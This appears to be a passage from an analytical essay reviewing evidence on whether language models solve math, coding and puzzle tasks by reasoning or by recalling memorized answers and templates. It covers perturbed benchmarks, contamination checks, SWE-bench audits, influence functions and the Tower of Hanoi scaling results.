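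Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked both objections on the full set. They reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others, and found a significant drop in only eight. The variants did contain larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the significance in four of the eight. One of the eight, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote its solution as a program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its drop was probably due to calculation errors. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns for the drops in two models, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

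I don't think this shows that the other 18 models are unaffected. With 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the 2024 conclusion about language models in general is now supported only for a few small ones.

Renaming a variable is a cleaner edit, since it can't make the mathematics harder. For *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard annual contest for North American undergraduates, and made variations of 100 of them. They changed only variable names in 63 and also changed constants in the other 37. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of 19 models, scored 41.9% on the original problems and lost 19.6 percentage points on the variations, nearly half its score. The other 18 models also did worse, ten of them by enough that the 95% confidence intervals did not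 overlap.

This is better evidence of memorization than GSM-Symbolic provides, and it concerns a model that was strong at the time. It is weakened because the headline figure pools the two kinds of edit, and Gulati and colleagues also reworded the problems. A drop on the 63 renamed problems alone would be stronger evidence. The contrast with school mathematics still makes sense, because a model that can work out an easy question loses little when it can't recall the answer, but it may be able to solve a Putnam problem only by recall.

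### An irrelevant sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues got much larger drops in accuracy by adding a detail that didn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

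Across all such questions, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the extra sentence generally did not restore its accuracy. These drops are too large to be sampling noise. A crude template would also produce them, if the model had learned that a number attached to "but" usually needs subtracting.

It is hard to decide whether a sentence is irrelevant. The kiwi example seems fair, because small kiwis are still kiwis. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question makes the comparison conditional on it.

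*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tests how much this matters. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant sentences, so the post's experiment used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable additions, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. One of the 117 mentions unpaid leave in a month the question isn't about. In one of the rejected additions, a review had reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change the score.

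On the unfiltered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like those of 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also tested in the original experiment, so its apparent failure in 2024 may have been largely a reasonable response to unclear questions.

The filter may have removed too much. A language model acting as judge may call a sentence ambiguous because the sentence misleads language models, and the filter would then discard exactly the questions that would expose a bad habit. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the additions instead of 12%, and the drops on its selection were also indistinguishable from zero. This eases the concern, but Claude Opus is also a language model, so people would still need to judge the sentences or answer the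 questions to settle it.

### A condition that defeats the usual method

A model with a general template can pass every test described so far, because the original method still works after the edit. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes edits that rule out the original method. Mathematically trained doctoral students made two edits to each of 279 problems, chosen from the hardest in MATH, a set of questions from American high-school competitions. The simple edit left the original method usable, while the hard edit changed about as little of the text but made the method fail. Both edits changed the answer, so a model couldn't score by repeating the old one.

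| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edits barely affected the two reasoning models at the top of the table, so their scores can't have come from memorizing answers alone. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, showed the pattern expected from narrow templates. Simple edits cut its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set, while its accuracy on test set problems was 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after.

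All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but Huang and colleagues designed those problems to need deeper mathematics. A solver that built a new problem model every time would lose points on them too, so o1-mini's 16-point drop can't be a measure of memorization. *MATH-Perturb* lacks a proper control, which would be a set of equally hard problems that don't resemble well-known ones.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true of a third of the orderings,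 so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that this sort of misapplied method accounted for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, these figures are rough. The diagnosis is more convincing because they considered only problems where the model had solved an easier version, and so had the old method to misapply.

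They also tried showing each model the original problem with its solution before asking the edited one. This helped nearly every model on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, for a net gain of under 5 points in most models. Some answers would change after any change to the prompt, so not all of the new errors came from models following the wrong example. But if models tend to use whatever method is available, one would expect this pattern, in which the original solution helps when it applies and does little overall when it doesn't.

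### Riddles with the trick removed

An edit that makes the question easier avoids the difficulty problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words of each so that the plain reading gives the answer. In one original riddle, a prisoner must choose between a room on fire, a room with an assassin, and a room with a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The lion's room is safe because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the prisoner should choose the first room.

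Nine models answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. In 90.8% of their errors on the look-alikes, they treated a question with no trick as if it had one.

Fascendini and colleagues scored any logically valid alternative answer as correct, which addresses the objection that a question phrased like a riddle invites a clever answer. They also gave the questions to 100 people, six questions each. People correctly answered 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes, while the models did better on the genuine riddles. People's higher score on the look-alikes suggests that the altered questions were not hopelessly ambiguous.

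To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve it (the odds were 1.43 times as high per standard deviation of recall) but less likely to solve the altered version (0.76 times as high). Noise or difficulty cannot easily explain why better recall had opposite effects on the two versions.

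A model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily rely on it when answering a look-alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles. Claude's score fell from 97.7% on the genuine riddles to 34.6% on the look-alikes, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, which is above the human score. The number of riddles they had memorized therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

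None of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment measures how models answer without deliberating. GPT-5 made far fewer illegal chess moves when it had room to reason, and reasoning might improve the answers here too. The 50.7% result is good evidence that the models have a strong habit, but it is not good evidence that they can't read the question.

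### Wording that prompts remembered code

The style of a question can also trigger a habit in more serious tasks than riddles. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model from Alibaba problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked it to work out the result for a particular input by reasoning in words. When the problems had their original wording, the model tried to write code in 38.7% of cases. When they retold the same tasks as everyday stories, it did so in 0.7%, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%.

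They attribute this to recall, arguing that the contest format leads the model to reconstruct memorized programs instead of working through the given case. Their breakdown suggests that code explains only part of the gain. With the original wording, responses without any code were right 27.2% of the time. If the model had never written code and had matched that figure throughout, its accuracy would have risen by only 3.4 of the 18.4 points. The rest must come from something else in the rewriting, such as a clearer statement of the task. Rewriting can easily raise accuracy in this way. When Zhang and colleagues let a model write the question with no constraints, accuracy reached 61.8%, and they judged those questions too simple.

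### Occasional slips and repeated failures

Repeated attempts can separate occasional slips from questions that a model always gets wrong. Alongside pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, there is a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and

pass^k = p^k

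With p = 0.97 and four attempts, pass@4 is above 99.999% and pass^4 is 88.5%.

Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, while another is always right on 97 of them and always wrong on the other three. Both average 97% on single attempts. With four attempts per question, the first model has a nearly 100% chance of getting at least one right (pass@4) and an 88.5% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). For the second model, both figures average 97% across the questions. A template that reliably gives the wrong answer to an edited problem should produce consistent failures like the second model's, while careless execution should produce occasional failures like the first's.

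In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 18 models. Their test, from Google DeepMind, has 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models succeed on 96% to 98% of single attempts and at least once in every family. They succeed on every attempt in an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families with at least one success is 80.1 points higher than the share in which every attempt succeeds.

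The top models' 85.8% is close to the 88.5% that independent errors at a rate of 3% would produce. Scattered errors are therefore a plausible explanation, but the result doesn't rule out memorized templates, since a model could fail one variant every time and still solve others in the same family. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

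Most of the remaining failures have little to do with stored solutions. Visual questions account for 73% of the wrong answers. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colors of certain letters in a neon sign. A model that fails to see a mug would get the count wrong even with a perfect method for counting. Extra reasoning also helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, which is consistent with the mistake happening before the reasoning starts.

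## Finding out what a model has already seen

A lower score on an edited problem is indirect evidence that a model has memorized the original. Researchers can also check directly for contamination, which means that the training data contained the test problems, their solutions or close equivalents. Which checks they can use depends on their access to the model and its training data. Most developers keep their training data secret, and many also hide the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, so an outsider often has only the model's replies.

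| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Training data and test | Word sequences that occur in both |
| Search for equivalents | Training data and test | Training problems with the same solution |
| Truncated question | The opening of a test question | The rest of the question, if the model remembers it |
| Removed reasoning | A test question and no room to reason | An answer, right or wrong |
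| Published order | A test in its original order and in shuffled orders | The probability the model gives to each order |
| Membership inference | One piece of text | A score for how familiar the text is |
| Cutoff comparison | Problems from before and after training | Any drop in the score after the cutoff |
| Fresh matched test | New questions written to resemble the old ones | Any drop from the old test to the new one |

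### Searching the training data

The simplest check looks for long runs of words that occur in both the training data and the test. A match doesn't prove that the model has seen the question, which may just quote a well-known passage, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats matches only as leads that a person must confirm. The bigger problem is that the check can miss puzzles with the same solution, such as one about a snail in a well and one about a frog in a well, if they share no long run of words.

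Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination gets past the usual filters. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for problems that would teach a model all it needs to solve a test problem. A separate network converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A language model then judged whether the closest pairs were equivalent.

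A search of 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems in the study. The filters that developers use caught very few of these equivalents. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The 50-character matching that OpenAI used for GPT-4 removed 6.5% of the Codeforces equivalents on its own.

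The 100% figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain many such functions. For exercises this basic, the search mostly measures how common they are. The Codeforces figure is more worrying. It is also probably too low, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data and the judge missed some equivalent problems that people had identified.

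### How far equivalent problems raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as long stories. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles, with worked solutions, then tested it on the originals of both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on each half. Because the model improved just as much on puzzles that had no equivalent in its new training data, the gain came from learning how to do puzzles of this kind, not from storing answers. Training on texts that merely resembled the puzzles made almost no difference.

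That was a high proportion of equivalents, so they repeated the experiment at a rate meant to be realistic, with four equivalents of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way beat the same models trained on clean data by 10 to 11 points on the half of the puzzles without equivalents. This is the best recent estimate of the effect, but it is probably too high for most benchmarks. The rate came from MBPP, whose exercises are widespread, whereas the search of Olmo 3's data found no equivalents of MuSR puzzles. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

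Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow because it mostly didn't carry over to related tests. The evidence for this is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test for MuSR, where guessing would score about 24%, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. In the MBPP experiment, the related test was not too hard for the model, and training on equivalents raised its score on that test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

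### Asking the model to finish the question

An investigator without access to the training data can give a model the start of a test question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the base-9 tests, did this with MATH-500, a selection of 500 questions from MATH. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to deduce the rest. Given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7.

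The next table shows how often two models completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

AIME is an American competition with 30 questions in each year's set. The last two tests came out after Qwen2.5, and its failure to complete their questions shows that it isn't just good at guessing how questions end. This comparison is needed because some endings are easy to guess. Even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of each. A failure to complete questions is weaker evidence than a success, since a model may have learned from a solution without retaining the wording of the question.

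This finding changed the interpretation of several teams' reports that Qwen models got better at mathematics when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect by giving a reward of 1 half the time, whatever the answer was. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, while Llama did not. They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady progress, but random rewards produced no reliable gain.

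They also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorized answer. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel on average. But the training algorithm limits how far a probability can move in one update, here to 20% of its starting value in either direction. At each limit, there is a net push back towards the starting value. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so these pushes cancel too. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, so only the upward push from the lower limit remains. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely, and on a memorized question they often give the right answer.

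The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is strong, but it is less clear that memory explains the whole effect of random rewards. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it already had without the usual chat formatting. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in type. They were long calculations with answers like 8586.00036544592, so new competition questions would have been a better control. Earlier researchers had suggested that random rewards strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which may be less useful for such calculations.

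### Answers with the reasoning removed

A model that answers a hard question without a chain of thought may be remembering the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this in 11 languages. They gave three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 questions followed by an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer immediately. On 250 school mathematics problems, the largest model got about 20% right at the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. On AIME questions, correct answers without reasoning were rare.

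A model that answers correctly without written reasoning may have memorized the answer, or it may have done a short calculation internally. To distinguish these, Liu, Zhao and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved without reasoning at least once in ten attempts, and changed one number in each. In English, the models still gave the old answer to between 27% and 32% of the edited problems. This overstates memorization somewhat, since about a tenth of the edits had left the answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the models solved 70% to 86% of them in English, again without reasoning.

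The results show that most of these answers were not rigidly tied to the original question, but they don't establish Liu, Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the models mostly recompute their answers. When the numbers were edited, the researchers counted only how often a model repeated the old answer, so they couldn't distinguish a model that calculated the new answer from one that gave a different wrong answer. A model could also recall a stored answer to a reworded question if the numbers were enough to trigger it.

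### Published order and membership inference

Two other methods need the model's token probabilities. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most models available only through an online interface don't provide these probabilities.

One method uses the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to favor it than any other order. An investigator can compute the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving the highest probability, so the method has a known rate of false alarms, which is unusual in this field. The calculation fails if the questions were ordered deliberately, such as from easy to hard. The method also misses contamination if the developer shuffled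 the questions before training or if the training data contained them one at a time, from different websites.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. One version, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. New text usually contains a few surprising words, so if even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model may have seen the text before. But a text full of stock phrases, such as a school mathematics problem, will get the same result even if it is new. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls these probes "noisy and contested". They also rely on familiar wording, so they are unlikely to detect that the model has seen the same problem in different words.

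### New questions

An investigator who cannot see the training data or the model's probabilities can still compare scores on old and new problems. The easiest way is to use problems from before and after the model's training ended, such as AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. But the later problems may be harder or easier, and 30 questions a year are too few to tell whether they are.

Writing a new test to match an old one controls for difficulty more carefully. The best-known example is GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some families of open models did worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The later GSM-Symbolic results agree with this, since the drops were mostly in small models.

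Even a carefully matched test can detect only fairly large effects. If a model scores about 80% on two sets of 1,000 questions each, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.8 percentage points. A gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. A test also stops being fresh once someone publishes it. And a model with web access may look up the answers during the test, which *Autonomous Research Agents* calls search-time contamination.

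### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

For a time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its changes work. The original fixes are public, so a model trained on code from the web may well have seen them.

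OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details of the fix. All three reproduced some fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote the correct change to a rule for usernames, including its line numbers.

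Other examples are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 got a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it proposed returning early in that case, as any competent programmer might. But its fix also covered a missing password, which is in the original fix but not in the hint. This indicates that the model had seen the original fix.

Flawed tasks can also reveal contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned. A model is unlikely to pass such a test unless it has seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its chain of thought included roughly which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the task didn't mention.

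OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how common recall is on SWE-bench Verified and how much it helps. Experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and judged whether the model supplied details it hadn't been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes cases where the model named only an affected file or function, which it may have guessed. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier experiment in which models identified file paths up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's tasks and up to 53% on tasks outside it.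 Guessing is less likely to explain the more than 18% of tasks where models recalled specific content from the fix or the tests.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the programs did. The class QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested. Most of the drop came from renaming, and almost none from rewording the reports. The models seem to have benefited more from familiarity with a famous project than from memory of the task's text.

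Recall also mattered less than the 65% figure might suggest. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% of the disguised tasks and 72.8% of the originals, though the disguised tasks took it about twice as many actions. In one task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to find its way around the disguised project, then submitted the same fix.

Unfamiliar names might make any project harder to work on, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. These equal scores don't rule out an effect from unfamiliar names alone. On the older benchmark, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, and a quarter of 19 is fewer than five tasks, a loss small enough for chance to hide.

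Another check compares a model's solution with the published one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, found that successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 bore little resemblance to the reference solutions, with similarity scores of at most 0.16. This is good evidence against copying, but a model that remembered the idea behind a fix and wrote its own code would also pass, so *SWE Atlas* doesn't claim to have ruled out memorization.

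### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A search of the training data can show that a document was there, but it can't show that the model used it. The ideal experiment would delete the document, train the model again and measure how the probability of its answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model alone:

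influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's loss on the document, which measures how badly it predicts the text, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradients ∇L and ∇f describe how L and f respond to small changes in the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss on the whole training set. Giving the document slightly more weight moves the parameters towards predicting it better. H⁻¹ determines how far they move against the opposing effect of the rest of the data, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in f. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely.

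A model with a single parameter θ shows how the estimate works. When the model is fitted by least squares to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, θ is their average, 5. Deleting the 9 would move θ to 3, a change of −2. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. Adding weight ε to the 9 therefore moves θ by an estimated 4ε. Deleting one of three numbers corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimated change is −1.33. The estimate is poor for three numbers, but for 1,000 it would be off by only 0.1%. Language models are harder because H is far too large to compute exactly and training usually stops before it reaches the minimum that the formula assumes.

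Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. Then they looked for the answers in the top 500 documents.

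| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For each of the twenty questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method in code or a formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another. To check whether similar wording alone explained the overlap, Ruis and colleagues tested similarly worded questions that needed no calculation, and these mostly didn't share influential documents.

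The missing answers are less informative than the shared methods, because an answer could rank highly only if it was among the 5 million documents sampled from the training data. Complete answers to the mathematics questions were rare in that sample. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of it directly, they found individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one.

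The rankings themselves may also be unreliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in *Under the Influence*, using small models and training data they controlled. They removed the sentences that supported a fact, trained a second model without them, and kept the facts that only the first model had learned. They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. The method did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top-ten sentences were of the right kind.

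If influence functions often miss the source of a known fact, then failing to find an answer in the top 500 documents is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The result about methods is less affected by this problem, because it depends on what the rankings did contain and on a pattern across many questions. In a separate experiment, Ruis and colleagues also found that removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data hurt its accuracy more than removing random ones. But Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models, so nobody knows how well their results carry over to the models Ruis and colleagues studied.

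### Stored answers and stored methods

Ruis and colleagues describe their models' approach to reasoning as unlike retrieval. That is true of retrieving answers, but the approach closely resembles retrieving a template. The slope formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), is a template with four slots. A model that learned it from a few web pages and filled in new numbers would produce the same results they found.

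Every method in this section can help rule out a stored answer, but none can distinguish a stored method from a problem model built for the occasion. Suppose a model has solved a problem, and these three explanations are equally likely. Suppose also that a contamination check comes back clean 10% of the time if the answer was stored and 90% of the time otherwise. After a clean result, the probability of a stored answer falls from 33% to 5%, and the other two explanations rise to 47% each. A more accurate check would bring the probability of a stored answer closer to zero, but the other two explanations would remain equally likely.

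The problem also arises with larger pieces of work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that Google reported no check for copied code, even though students write simple operating systems as coursework and many are online. They added that patterns memorized in training could have made the task easy even if the agents copied nothing. A check for copied code would have settled only the first objection.

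Widening the search from equivalent problems to any problem solved by the same method can be informative only where the method itself might be new. For school mathematics or routine programming, such a search would nearly always find a match, because textbooks teach those methods. A novelty audit of a research proof therefore looks for earlier uses of its ideas as well as earlier proofs of the result.

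## Making known puzzles larger or more deeply nested

Another way to prevent a model from relying on stored answers is to keep a puzzle's rules but make it too large for any stored answer to fit. Someone who understands long multiplication can multiply ten-digit numbers, given enough paper and time, but a pattern fitted to three-digit examples may fail at four digits. A model that has the procedure should therefore succeed at any size, within the limits of its memory and its ability to avoid mistakes, though those limits matter a great deal.

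The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n disks. The disks start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the n − 1 onto it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

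Suppose a solver knows this procedure but makes random slips. If it gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect run is p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | Perfect run at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
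| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time but the twelve-disk puzzle only 2% of the time, although it understands both equally well. Making a tenth as many errors would let it make about ten times as many moves before failing, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so it could handle only about three more disks. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse.

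### Matching pieces of a computation

In 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To investigate, Dziri, Lu and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results in *Faith and Fate* (2023). For 7 × 49, one step computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6. Another computes 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Longer numbers give deeper and wider graphs.

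"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it on worked steps didn't fix this, and neither did training it long past the point where its accuracy levelled off. The same thing happened with logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house.

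Dziri and colleagues proposed that the model was matching pieces of each new computation to pieces it had seen in training. Complete chains of steps from a problem appeared in the training data much more often when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This is only a correlation, and common chains may also be easier, such as those that multiply by 0 or 1. More damagingly, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems came with at least one error in the written steps, so those steps can't have produced the answers. Narrow templates are a good explanation for GPT-3's results.

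Dziri and colleagues' theoretical argument, meant to cover language models in general, is less convincing. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a solver that has gone wrong recovers with probability c, the chance of being right after many steps settles at c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, that chance is about 1%. They assume that c is tiny because they consider only accidental recovery, but a reasoning model can reread its work and fix it. If c were 9% and ε still 1%, the chance would be 90%.

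### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the size test on models that reason before they answer, using four puzzles that they could enlarge at will.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping one checker of the other color | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
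| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, while reasoning helped on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large puzzles, starting at around eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

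Two other results suggested that the failures were not just careless mistakes. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems and have trouble even following steps they are given.

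The algorithm result is weaker than it sounds because the models probably knew the Hanoi procedure already, so being given it again shouldn't have made much difference. Shojaee and colleagues respond that Checker Jumping is less familiar and showed the same pattern. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a backtracking search, which tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still has to do all the searching.

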